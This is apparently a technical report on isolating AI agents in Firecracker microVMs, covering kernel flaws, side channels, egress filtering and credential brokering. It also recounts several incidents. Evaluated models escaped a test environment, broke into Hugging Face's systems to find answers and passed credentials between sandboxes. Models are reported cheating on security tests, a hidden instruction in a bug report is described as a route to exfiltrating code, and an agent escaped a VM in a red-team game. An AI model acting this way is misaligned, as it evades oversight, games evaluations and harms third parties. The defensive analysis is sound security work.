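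Firecracker's developers later fixed another jailer flaw, which affected only ARM servers. It doesn't appear among the five recorded flaws, so the public count is incomplete. As antiTree describes it, the jailer changed the owner of a file without checking that it was the right one. An attacker who could tamper with the directory might have gained control of a different file on the host. The attack depended on so many other conditions that antiTree did not consider the flaw itself very interesting.

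The post instead considers an attacker who had already taken over the VMM. The seccomp filter would have done little to stop that attacker from exploiting a flaw like this, because the attacker could get around it with io_uring.

The jailer's other restrictions would still help. The attacker could change only those files in the VMM's own directory that an ordinary user may change. But a program running as root might later trust something in that directory. An operator can reduce this risk by giving every microVM a new directory and never running the jailer in an old one.

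### The patch window

A fix protects customers only after the operator installs it on every host. The time between the first private report of a flaw and that moment is the *patch window*. For CVE-2026-99312, the main dates in 2026 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 21 | KVM's developers learn of the flaw |
| November 2 | They merge a fix |
| November 17 | Linux developers release corrected versions of several kernel series |
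| November 18 | Terra publishes its analysis |
| November 21 | Debian's stable releases are still vulnerable |

KVM's developers took 12 days to merge a fix, and corrected kernels came out 15 days later. Because Linux is open source, an attacker who studies new kernel changes during those 15 days may recognize a security fix and work out the flaw before anyone announces it.

After Linux developers release a corrected kernel, each Linux distribution has to test and package it, and the delay can vary by days or weeks. Kernels that fix Januscape came out on July 4, and the researcher published the flaw with a working exploit on July 6. AlmaLinux had an update on July 9, according to OSV's *ALSA-2026:36957* (2026). Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned its users that Talos Linux, a version of Linux for running containers, had no corrected release when the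 exploit appeared.

Cozystack, which makes cloud software that runs on Talos, told users to turn off nested virtualization until Talos released a new kernel. Its later post, *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026), acknowledges that some users could not do so. Those users had to either stop running untrusted guests or accept the risk in the meantime.

PwnEscape's window was probably longer. The contest ran from August 18 to September 1, according to Techzine's *Vercel offers $1 million for hacking its AI sandbox*. If Yibelo reported the flaw before the contest ended, at least 44 days passed before the flaw became public on October 15. All three of AlmaLinux's supported major versions were vulnerable, and on October 16 it had corrected kernels ready for testing but not yet for production.

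The last step is to update the hosts. A server normally has to restart to use a new kernel, which interrupts every guest on it. Without live migration, a Firecracker operator has to wait for running microVMs to end, as AWS does with Lambda. An AI agent's sandbox may have to run for days, so its operator might need to snapshot it and restore it on an updated server.

A *live patch* avoids the restart by replacing the faulty code in a running kernel. DigitalOcean used one for CVE-2026-99312, and its customers didn't have to do anything. Live patches suit small corrections like this one, but somebody has to prepare and test each patch for the exact kernel in use, which is easier for a large cloud provider than for a small sandbox company.

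Even if operators update quickly, the update doesn't tell them whether someone used the flaw earlier. The Hacker News reports that there is no guidance for detecting past attacks through CVE-2026-99312. Operators with valuable secrets on an exposed host may therefore replace them, even without evidence of an attack.

### One kernel under many providers

A flaw in Firecracker's PCI code affects only operators who turn PCI on, but a flaw in the Linux network code can affect hosts that run Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU, whichever company owns them. Vercel made the same point when it described PwnEscape as a risk to shared infrastructure in general.

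This also limits how much a customer gains by using several providers. Suppose each of two sandbox companies has a 5% chance of being vulnerable to an escape in a given week. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are vulnerable at once is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the risk comes entirely from the kernel they share, and both update at the same speed, the chance is still 5%. Using a second company helps with business failures and outages, but much less with flaws like PwnEscape.

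Shared flaws are also harder to disclose fairly. Terra reported CVE-2026-99312 through DigitalOcean's reward program, and Yibelo found PwnEscape in Vercel's contest. The company that receives such a report can start protecting its customers immediately, while its competitors may not know they are vulnerable. Telling every provider in advance would give them all time to prepare, but so many companies run Linux hosts that a leak would become more likely.

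## Information leaks through shared processors

MicroVMs on the same server share its processor, so one guest can affect how long another's operations take. An attacker can sometimes work out secrets from those delays, even if the host's software has no flaws. This is a *side channel*, a leak through timing or shared hardware state rather than an interface meant for passing data.

### How timing reveals a secret

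Many of these leaks involve a *cache*, a small, fast memory in the processor that holds recently used data. A read from the cache nearest the core takes about a nanosecond, while a read from main memory takes closer to 100.

Suppose a victim's encryption program uses four bits of a secret key to choose which of 16 table rows to read, and each row goes into a different part of the cache. An attacker who shares that cache first fills it with their own data. When the victim reads row 11, the processor removes some of the attacker's data to make room. The attacker then times reads of their own data, and the slow read shows that the victim used row 11. This gives the attacker four bits of the key without reading any of the victim's memory.

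Careful programmers avoid table lookups that depend on a key, but *speculative execution* puts other data at risk. A processor often reaches a branch in a program before it has the data that determines which path to take. It predicts the path using *branch predictors*, which record the outcomes of earlier branches, and starts executing that path without waiting for the data. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results.

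A program might check that a number is below 16 before reading that entry in a list. After many valid numbers, the processor predicts that the check will pass. If the next number is 500, the processor may read memory far beyond the list, which could contain part of a password, and use that value to choose what to read next. When the check fails, the processor discards both values, but the data from the second read stays in the cache. An attacker can time memory reads to find out which data was cached, and from that work out the secret value. This kind of attack, published in 2018, is called *Spectre*.

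A related group of attacks, *microarchitectural data sampling* (MDS), reads data from small buffers inside a core. The processor briefly passes leftover data from a buffer to the wrong instruction, then corrects the mistake, but again leaves a trace in the cache.

### Why second-level page tables don't stop these leaks

Second-level page tables limit which memory a guest can read, but they don't stop these leaks. In the cache example, the attacker reads only their own memory. In a Spectre attack, the victim's own code reads the victim's memory, which the tables allow. In an MDS attack, the data comes from a buffer inside the core, and the processor passes it on before finishing its check of the access.

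On some older Intel processors, a flaw called *L1 Terminal Fault* (L1TF) can let page numbers in a guest's own tables refer directly to host memory, which they normally never do. While executing instructions speculatively, the processor can skip the second-level table and treat such a number as a host physical page number. If the core's nearest cache, the *L1 cache*, holds data from that page, the guest may be able to learn it.

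Two microVMs share a core's buffers, nearest caches and branch predictors if they take turns on that core. With *simultaneous multithreading* (SMT), which Intel calls hyperthreading, they may share them at the same time. Guests on different cores often share a larger *last-level cache*, and *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) shows that sharing this cache can be enough for an attack. All guests on a server may also share its memory chips.

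### What Firecracker's host guidance blocks

Firecracker's developers publish recommendations for setting up a host. Every measure below is the operator's task, because the VMM doesn't apply any of them itself:

| Measure | What it blocks | Where the operator applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off SMT | Leaks between guests running on one core at the same time | Firmware or host kernel |
| Kernel page-table isolation | Meltdown, an attack that lets a program read kernel memory | Host kernel |
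| Branch-predictor barriers | One program influencing the processor's guesses in another | Host kernel and microcode |
| Flush the L1 cache before a guest runs | L1TF reads of data left there by the host or another guest | KVM and microcode |
| Turn off swapping, or encrypt it | Guest memory remaining on a drive | Host kernel |
| Turn off samepage merging | One guest detecting that another has an identical page | Host kernel |
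| Avoid shared files | One guest detecting which parts of a file another has used | Placement of disk images and snapshots |
| Use memory that resists Rowhammer | Changes to another guest's data | Choice of hardware |

Page-table isolation removes most of the kernel's memory from the page tables the processor uses while an ordinary program runs. On the host, it mainly guards against a hijacked VMM or another host process. The guest kernel needs its own protections to isolate programs inside the guest from one another.

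Guests restored from the same snapshot file share that file, so this method conflicts with avoiding shared files. Sharing is a smaller concern when all the guests belong to one customer. Keeping separate copies for different customers uses more memory, and so does turning off samepage merging.

*Rowhammer* can change data as well as reveal it. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can disturb the electrical charge in nearby rows and flip bits there, even if those rows belong to another guest. Resistant memory refreshes at-risk rows more often, and error correction can repair some of the bit flips that still occur.

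Turning off SMT can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*. But on affected Intel processors, software cannot fully prevent L1TF and MDS attacks while SMT is on, according to the documentation for Flatcar, a version of Linux for running containers. Flatcar still leaves SMT on by default because only some workloads need the protection.

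Agache and colleagues consider all these measures necessary in a public cloud, and AWS uses them for Lambda and Fargate. They accept that operators with less demanding needs may skip some. They also warn that Firecracker does not protect against leaks through power use or temperature, so operators must handle these separately.

### Testing the guidance on Firecracker

Weissman and colleagues tested whether this guidance was enough by running published attack programs on an Intel Skylake server, both directly on the host and in Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. The two Firecracker versions gave the same results.

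Two sets of programs tested MDS leaks. One set used a group of flaws named Medusa, and the other used RIDL and related flaws. The researchers tried turning off SMT and having the host kernel clear the core's buffers when it switches between programs:

| Attack programs that worked in Firecracker | Stopped by turning off SMT alone | Stopped by also clearing buffers on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Medusa, 5 combinations of attacker and victim | 1 | 5 |
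| RIDL and related flaws, 7 programs | 5 | 7 |

AWS's guidance recommended turning off SMT but didn't mention clearing buffers. Most versions of Linux clear them by default, so many operators would have had that protection anyway. Clearing them only in the guest kernel gave much less protection.

One Medusa combination leaked data between two microVMs but not between two ordinary processes on the host, so virtualization can occasionally create a leak. The researchers think the extra layer of memory addresses is responsible.

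The researchers tested Spectre attacks with all the recommended protections turned on. These stopped attacks that manipulate predictions about where a function will return. Attacks on predictions about yes-or-no decisions, like the list check above, still leaked data between two microVMs that took turns on one core, so turning off SMT didn't help. Linux's protections against this type of attack mainly cover the kernel, not a customer's program.

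A third type of attack manipulates the processor's predictions about where a program will jump next. It leaked data between microVMs only when they ran on the same core at the same time. The researchers suspect that a bug in Linux had turned off the relevant protection.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The researchers fixed both microVMs to the same core, turned off the random placement of code and data in memory for the Spectre tests between microVMs, and used victim programs designed to leak. They also kept old microcode because an update would have disabled a processor feature that some of the attacks needed. The results therefore show which barriers can fail, but not how easily an attacker could steal a real customer's key.

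AWS told the researchers that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker alone provides no such protection and planned to update its guidance.

### VMScape

Weissman and colleagues concluded that the host kernel was probably safe from Spectre attacks by a guest, because KVM applies protections at every VM entry and exit. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found that a guest could still attack the VMM, using a method they named *VMScape*.

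Linux normally clears the branch predictors when it switches from one process to another. But a guest and its VMM belong to the same process, so Linux doesn't switch processes when an exit reaches the VMM, and the VMM could run with predictions that the guest had influenced. According to Semiconductor Engineering's summary of their paper, the researchers used this to read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process on an AMD Zen 4 processor at 32 bytes a second. That memory included disk encryption keys, and at this speed a 32-byte key takes one second to copy once the attacker has found it.

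The researchers reported that the flaw affected AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page lists more Intel processors, including some Skylake processors, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer.

Linux now fixes the flaw by clearing the branch predictors after a guest runs, before the VMM runs again. Linux skips this step when KVM handles an exit without the VMM, so the slowdown depends on how often the guest needs the VMM. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* gives a typical slowdown of about 1%. Intel states in *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) that its existing protections are sufficient once Linux applies them to VMMs.

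Firecracker's VMM also runs as an ordinary process, so its operators need the same kernel update. However, each Firecracker process serves only one guest, so most of the memory a guest could read this way would be its own, unless the operator had put keys or other secrets in the VMM.

AMD's upcoming Zen 6 processors have a new feature that separates predictions made in different contexts. A Linux patch lists Zen 6 as unaffected by VMScape, according to *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

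### Leaks in real clouds and on newer processors

VMScape leaked data from the attacker's own VMM. *Rain* was the first public demonstration, in realistic conditions, of reading another guest's data on a commercial cloud. The attack combined L1TF, known since 2018, with a common pattern in host code that developers had considered harmless by itself.

According to the research group VUSec, the attack on Google Cloud revealed which other customers were on the machine, which programs they were running, and a web server's encryption key. *Rain* (2026) reports that getting the key took 15 hours on average on a busy machine. The researchers rented dedicated hosts to avoid exposing real customers. CyberScoop reports that Google paid them more than $150,000, and that AWS had limited the leak on its servers to non-sensitive host data. Both companies ran KVM-based clouds, so the difference suggests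 that how an operator sets up the host matters a great deal.

Some newer processors have similar problems. In November 2026, Google warned of three flaws in AMD's Zen 5 server processors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). An attacker on the same core might use them to learn data from other programs or the kernel. AMD had said that two of the flaws didn't affect Zen 5.

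Google had already blocked leaks between its virtual machines and from the host. Customers still had to update their guest kernels and then stop and restart their machines to protect the programs inside them. An operator running Firecracker on a bare-metal server also has to install the fixes for the host. Neither Google nor AMD reported any real attacks.

Another 2026 attack affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT showed that it lets an ordinary Linux program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 92% accuracy, according to 快科技's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026). In five of ten tests, the program found and read the file of scrambled account passwords, after 18 minutes on average. Linux now has a fix. A microVM's separate kernel would also help, because the attack would reach only the guest's kernel.

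Language runtimes face additional risks because they often keep several customers' code in one process. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an attack on the compilers that such runtimes use to generate machine code while a program runs.

### What limits an attacker

These leaks are slow compared with those caused by software flaws. At VMScape's rate of 32 bytes a second, it would take about 126 years to copy the 127 gigabytes that researchers read through the KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312. But an attacker who wants only a key or a password needs very little data.

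The attacker must first run code on the right machine, and the provider chooses the machine. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) studies how attackers can get their code placed next to a victim's on serverless platforms. Suppose a provider has 10,000 servers, a victim has microVMs on 20 of them, and an attacker manages to start microVMs on 500 random servers. Each of the victim's servers then has a 5% chance of also hosting the attacker, so the chance of at least one match is:

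1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The attacker also has to recognize the match, and many attacks require the attacker to run on the same core as the victim. The host's scheduler controls when the two share a core and may move either guest at any time.

Other programs add noise because they use the caches too. An attacker can average many measurements to reduce it. If single timings vary with a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent timings varies by σ/√*n*. To make a delay of *d* five times as large as that variation, the attacker needs:

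*n* = (5σ / *d*)²

With a delay of 100 nanoseconds and a standard deviation of 400 nanoseconds, the attacker needs 400 measurements. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs 1,600. A crowded server therefore slows the attacker down, but it also provides more neighbors to spy on.

Short-lived guests give an attacker less time. The attack in *Rain* took 15 hours on average, longer than the 12-hour maximum lifetime that Lambda set for a microVM in 2020. A faster attack could still succeed, and an attacker has much longer in an AI agent's sandbox that runs for days.

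An operator can remove much of the risk by giving a tenant its own cores. Other tenants then can't use those cores' buffers, nearest caches or branch predictors, although they may still share the last-level cache and the memory chips. A dedicated host removes the other tenants, but leaks between the tenant's own guests, or from the host to a guest, remain possible.

Dedicated hardware is often too expensive for small functions. The 48-core server in AWS's tests had enough memory for about 3,000 functions of 128 megabytes, but only 48 could have their own core. A company that runs its own AI agents on its own server avoids most of this problem because it has no other tenants. The *Rain* researchers told CyberScoop that ordinary users have little to fear from these flaws, but cloud companies should worry because they sell "remote code execution as a service".

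### Confidential virtual machines

A *confidential virtual machine* uses the processor to encrypt a guest's memory and control access to it, so that even the host can't read it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The guest can obtain a signed report of the software it started with, which lets a customer check that software before sending secrets.

Encrypting a guest's memory is mainly useful to a customer who doesn't trust the company that runs the server. A sandbox operator trusts its own host but not the guest. Encryption doesn't stop a hostile program from sending malformed requests to the VMM or timing a shared cache, and it makes the program harder for the operator to inspect.

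Confidential virtual machines could still help other tenants if an attacker escaped a guest and took over the host, because the remaining guests' memory would stay encrypted. This protection has weaknesses, however. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on SEV-SNP by someone who controls the hypervisor. Skyfall recovered a disk encryption key from a test guest. Mior could also change the guest's memory and fake its signed report. It worked in all 1,000 attempts, but the attacker also needed control of the server's BIOS.

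A third attack, DDRop, works against both SEV-SNP and TDX. It requires control of the server and a device attached to its memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). According to the Mior researchers, their attack gives a host no new power over ordinary virtual machines, which already have to trust the host.

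## Network access and credentials inside an intact microVM

An AI agent can do harm through access its operator deliberately gave it, without using a side channel or escaping the microVM. Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report, follows an instruction an attacker hid in it, and uploads a company's private code to the attacker's website. The processor, KVM and the VMM have all worked correctly, because a network card is supposed to send data to other computers.

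An agent could also misuse an access token, a folder it shares with the host, or a *package mirror*, a service that stores copies of software packages. Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences". *Egress control* limits which outside systems the guest may contact. The host enforces these limits, so even root in the guest can't change them.

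Blocking all traffic is safest, but many agents need to download packages or fetch code. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes one mode that blocks everything and another that allows only listed destinations. A Vercel sandbox can reach the whole public internet unless the customer sets a policy that restricts it.

### One request through the host's checks

Suppose an agent's program requests a private bug report from GitHub. GitHub requires an access token, but the guest doesn't have one.

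Vercel's firewall runs on the host and intercepts the guest's traffic. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source research system that also uses Firecracker but gives the guest no network card. The guest can only pass its requests to a *proxy*, a host program that makes connections on its behalf. In both systems, the request goes through roughly the same steps:

1. The program needs the numeric address of api.github.com. Vercel's firewall intercepts the lookup and compares the name with the customer's list. In Tracekit Box, the proxy does the lookup itself.
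2. The host checks the address. Tracekit Box refuses private networks, the host's own addresses, and the *metadata service*, from which a cloud server can get its own credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so a second lookup can't replace it with another.
3. The program starts an encrypted connection with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Its opening message normally contains the server's name in readable form, and the host checks that name too. For most permitted sites, the host then passes the encrypted data along without reading it.
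4. Because this request needs a token, the host decrypts it. To do so, it uses a *certificate authority*, an issuer of digital proofs of identity, that it created for this sandbox alone and that the guest trusts. The host adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.
5. GitHub's response comes back through the host. Tracekit Box removes any copy of the token from the response before the guest receives it.

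Each check gives the host only part of the picture:

| What the host checks | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the lookup | Whether the domain is on the list | What the program will send there |
| Numeric address | Whether the connection leads to a forbidden network | Which of several sites at that address the program wants |
| Server name in the TLS message | Which site the connection names | Which site the encrypted request names |
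| Decrypted request | Its path, headers and contents | Whether the data should leave, and what the site will do with it |

A DNS lookup can leak data even if the program never connects to anything, because a domain's servers receive the full name the program asked about. Ghosh notes that, according to a September 2026 OpenAI report, one of the company's research agents reached an outside chatbot through DNS lookups, which its network filter did not cover. Tracekit Box therefore doesn't look up an unlisted name until a person on the host approves it.

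Other products allow more traffic. When a customer filters by domain, E2B by default also allows all traffic to Google's public DNS server, not just DNS queries. The customer can choose other servers or none.

The server name can differ from the site named in the encrypted request, which matters because one company's servers may host thousands of unrelated sites. Vercel warns that a request can sometimes reach a site other than the one on the allowlist. It recommends allowing only names whose servers host nothing else, or having the firewall decrypt the request.

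Vercel's rules are also easy to misread. If a customer allows a range of IP addresses, traffic to those addresses skips the domain checks. If a rule adds a token only to requests for one path, requests for other paths still go through without the token. To block them, the customer must add a final rule that rejects everything else.

### Keeping tokens out of the guest

Adding the token on the host is called *credential brokering*. It keeps the token out of the guest, where hostile code could copy it and use it from anywhere until someone revoked it. Cloudflare (2026) does the same for its sandboxes and also creates a separate certificate authority for each one.

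Hostile code can still use a brokered token while the sandbox is running. If the token allows deleting a repository (a project's code and history), the hostile code can send a deletion request and the host will add the token to it. Brokering therefore works best with a token that permits very little.

The broker is also part of the trusted computing base, since it interprets hostile requests and holds the real keys. The part of Tracekit Box that does this has about 4,600 lines of code, more than three times as many as Firecracker's virtual disk had in 2020. Fuzzing the whole system found nine flaws, six of them in this part. One could have sent a real key to the wrong site. Ghosh fixed all nine, and the system passed its 13 scripted end-to-end tests. But nobody has tested it with a capable agent trying to escape, and it does not use Firecracker's jailer.

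Docker Sandboxes, a finished product, had a similar flaw. Its users can install kits, which are ready-made agent configurations from other developers, and approve where each kit may send a key. The host recorded the approved destinations but did not check them before adding the key. A later update to the kit could therefore send the user's real key to an attacker without new approval, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026).

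Docker introduced the flaw on September 15 and fixed it on November 30, in version 0.55.0. There are no reports of attacks. The researcher who found the flaw rated its severity 6.9 and Docker rated it 5.6 under the same scoring system, because they disagreed about whether to count harm to the online account that a stolen key gives access to. Most of the damage would occur in that account, since the virtual machine was never breached.

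### OpenAI's evaluation incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got out of the test environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) states that the environment had no direct internet access. The models could install packages only through an internal mirror, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it.

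The agents ran in containers, so the incident was not a direct test of a microVM. In its later technical report, OpenAI describes how two agents gained root on the virtual machines around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it got through the mirror. A microVM for each agent might have prevented the agents from taking over the surrounding virtual machines, but it would not have protected the mirror, which had to accept requests from the agents to be useful.

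Agents working on separate tasks also used the mirror to pass messages and credentials between sandboxes. At first they did not have to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Giving each sandbox its own read-only login makes this kind of contact much harder.

No outsider had told the agents to attack anything, but many of them were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. An egress rule can also leave an agent stuck if it blocks something the task requires. For example, OpenAI found that an agent had attacked the mirror in May after receiving a task with links it could not open. An operator can reduce this risk by checking that each task is possible under its network policy.

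Models from other companies also break the rules of tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

After the incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all work in that research environment, removed the mirror, and initially blocked all outbound traffic. OpenAI concluded in its report that blocking direct internet access is not enough if agents can reach and exploit shared services. Those services, like the VMM, therefore need to be updated promptly and kept to as few features as possible.

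### The flaw in Vercel's filtering

In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in Vercel's network filtering. A hostile program could get data to a forbidden server by making an approved server contact it, without any direct contact from the sandbox (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). This flaw was separate from PwnEscape, which broke the microVM boundary on the same service.

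Vercel had not fixed the flaw when Smalley's article appeared on October 13, and it does not appear to have announced a fix since. AIR said Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule this out.

The host can check only the connections that pass through it, so an allowlist's protection also depends on how the approved servers behave. Until there is a fix, customers can block all traffic while an agent handles private data. Brokering credentials also helps, because a key that never enters the guest can't leak from it this way.

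### The narrowest grants for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a company's private Python project. The agent needs network access to the project's repository and Python's public package index. To keep the example simple, the program that calls the language model runs outside the guest and only sends commands in.

A developer might give the agent their own GitHub token and full internet access. That token would typically let the agent change every repository the developer can change. A much narrower arrangement is possible:

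1. The host puts only the project's list of required packages into a new guest. The guest may download from the two servers of the package index and nowhere else.
2. After installing the packages, the host blocks all traffic. Vercel can change a sandbox's policy like this without restarting it, though the operator should confirm that the change took effect.
3. The host downloads the repository with a token that can only read that one project. It copies the code into the guest without the token or any files that contain passwords.
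4. The agent fixes the bug and runs the tests offline.
5. The agent's changes return to the host as a *patch*, a file that lists every changed line. A person reviews the patch before anyone adds it to the project.

The private code arrives after the network closes, so a malicious package has no private code to steal while it can still send data. If the agent also has to read bug reports as it works, the host can allow only requests to read this project's reports and add a read-only token to each request.

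| What the agent needs | Narrowest grant | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A copy of one repository, with no token | The agent can damage the copy |
| Packages | Downloads from two servers, before the code arrives | A malicious package can stay in the guest and alter the agent's work |
| Bug reports, if necessary | Read requests for one project, with a token that the host adds | A report can contain instructions that mislead the agent |
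| A way to return its work | A patch for a person to review | The reviewer can miss a harmful change |

Some projects need new packages partway through the work, so the package index has to stay reachable. Ghosh warns that Go's main package service fetches code from other sites at a user's request, so a hostile program could use it to send private data to one of those sites. Tracekit Box can't prevent this, because it controls which servers the agent contacts but not what those servers do next. A company can avoid the problem by using its own mirror that holds only packages it has already approved.

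### Work that leaves the sandbox

In July 2026, Pillar Security published a series on sandbox escapes by AI coding agents. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes an agent that stayed inside the sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran.

Software projects contain many files that list commands for a code editor to run or tell a server to test or publish the project after every change. If the agent shares a folder with the host, a command it wrote may run with all the developer's permissions as soon as the editor or server reads one of these files. The microVM offers no protection then because the command runs outside it.

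Tracekit Box accepts changes only as a patch and checks every file in it before writing any to the project. It needs the user's explicit consent to write files that control editors, automatic tests or credentials. For projects on GitHub, Ghosh also recommends dividing the work into three jobs. In the first, the agent writes code in a microVM while its model key stays on the host. The second job tests the code and has no secrets. The third can change the repository but never runs the project's code.

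These precautions cover code that runs automatically, but the agent's ordinary code will also run eventually, perhaps on a server with access to customer records. A harmful line in that code looks like any other change to the project, and tests may pass if the line takes effect only in circumstances they don't cover. The operator can limit the damage by also restricting the finished program's network access and the permissions its tokens grant.

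Output other than code needs similar care. A web page that an agent creates as a report can contact an outside server when someone opens it, and the reader's computer probably has no egress rules. Opening the page in a sandbox without network access prevents this.

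## Whether the boundary holds against AI systems that can find software flaws

Whether a microVM provides enough isolation depends on what the code does, how good the model behind it is at finding flaws, how long the model can keep trying, and how much damage an escape would do. A microVM is almost certainly enough for an agent that runs a project's tests for ten minutes on a server nobody else uses, but it may not be enough for a model that spends twelve hours attacking software on a server full of other customers' data.

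### An agent told to escape

In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He set it a game in which it had to break out of a virtual machine and read a particular file on the host. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes the results. Dinaburg started with the QEMU and KVM setup he normally used as a sandbox, updated the host's software after each success, and also tried Firecracker:

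| Host software | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU on Debian 12, with an outdated kernel | One known flaw in KVM (Januscape) | The host crashed |
| The same, with Debian's latest kernel | Two flaws in QEMU's networking library that its developers had already fixed | Escape |
| The latest QEMU and networking library, built with only the features he needed | Three new flaws and one already fixed, in QEMU, KVM and the networking library | Escape |
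| Firecracker | Linux kernel flaws that its developers had already fixed | The host crashed |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes from QEMU, but in the first case the agent only crashed the host, about an hour after it started. Dinaburg has no doubt that the agent would have escaped with more work. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours at a stretch, abandoned approaches that failed, and needed little from Dinaburg except restarts when the computer froze.

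One person ran this test on one computer, so it can't show how often such an agent would succeed. Several conditions also favored the agent. The test used Debian 12, an older version of Linux that receives some fixes late. Januscape works only if the host offers nested virtualization, which most sandboxes don't need. The agent could download code and research papers, and a commenter on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) doubted it would have done nearly as well without them. Dinaburg had also turned off the processor's protections against information leaks, but this probably mattered little because the agent tried to use such leaks and found them too unreliable.

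The agent also ran outside the guest and controlled it remotely. Dinaburg did this because he expected escape attempts to crash the guest. An agent that ran entirely inside a sandbox might lose its notes in a crash, and the crash would warn the operator. Because the agent started on the host, it could have cheated, though Dinaburg could check the final exploit for that.

The third result is the hardest to dismiss because Dinaburg had already replaced the outdated QEMU software and removed features he didn't need, and the agent still found new flaws in what remained. The Firecracker result is encouraging but much weaker evidence. The agent didn't escape, but even an attack that works 90% of the time fails one time in ten, and Dinaburg thinks the agent might have escaped with more time. On a shared server, crashing the host would also have stopped every other tenant's guest.

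### Vercel's challenge

For two weeks from August 18, 2026, Vercel offered rewards for breaking out of the Firecracker sandboxes in its production service. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told The Stack that he wanted to show what the most advanced AI models can and cannot do against real defenses.

According to Vercel (2026), each report could earn between $1,000 and $50,000, with the top reward for reading or changing another tenant's data. Vercel also paid for crashing another tenant's sandbox, reaching a forbidden network destination or stealing a key kept outside the guest. Participants had to demonstrate the problem on a live sandbox, not just point to suspicious code. Breaking out of the Linux container inside each microVM didn't count on its own, because Vercel's security model already assumes that an attacker has full control of the guest kernel.

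The challenge produced one critical finding, PwnEscape. Yibelo told The Hacker News that "the primary reasoning engine" was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not the security model that Dinaburg tested. Yibelo's team directed the investigation, challenged the model's conclusions and checked the promising ones on its own computers. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the team found the underlying flaw within three days. Turning it into a full escape took longer. Rauch confirmed the finding on October 3, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), and Yibelo credits Vercel with notifying other affected providers.

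One critical finding in two weeks is a respectable result for a system that people were invited to attack. But Vercel can't calculate an escape rate from it without knowing how many people took part and how long they worked. A $50,000 reward may also be too small to attract someone who already has a working escape, since an exploit that affects many cloud companies could be worth much more to a criminal or a government.

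The model's contribution is also hard to separate from the researchers'. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run), with no safeguards, to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to reproduce its ideas, and wrote a fuzzing program, but it did not escape. Yibelo's team succeeded with a different model and expert guidance, and either could explain the difference. Dinaburg's agent needed much less guidance but had an easier target.

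### What the two sides disagree about

Dinaburg concludes that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer contain an agent with these skills. His main argument is that a general-purpose virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that an agent can now search all of it in hours. He would treat such an agent as an *advanced persistent threat*, a security term for a skilled attacker with the resources to keep trying. Schneier, who writes on security, agrees with him about virtual machines.

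One objection to Dinaburg's test is that QEMU is the wrong kind of sandbox, because it supports old hardware and operating systems that an AI agent doesn't need. In a response that a commenter relays on Schneier's blog, the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that one of the new flaws was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and 2003, and that he thought the feature should be retired. Dinaburg largely accepts the objection, since his first suggestion is to use a virtual machine monitor designed for security, such as Firecracker. The dispute is therefore over how much safer such a monitor makes the host.

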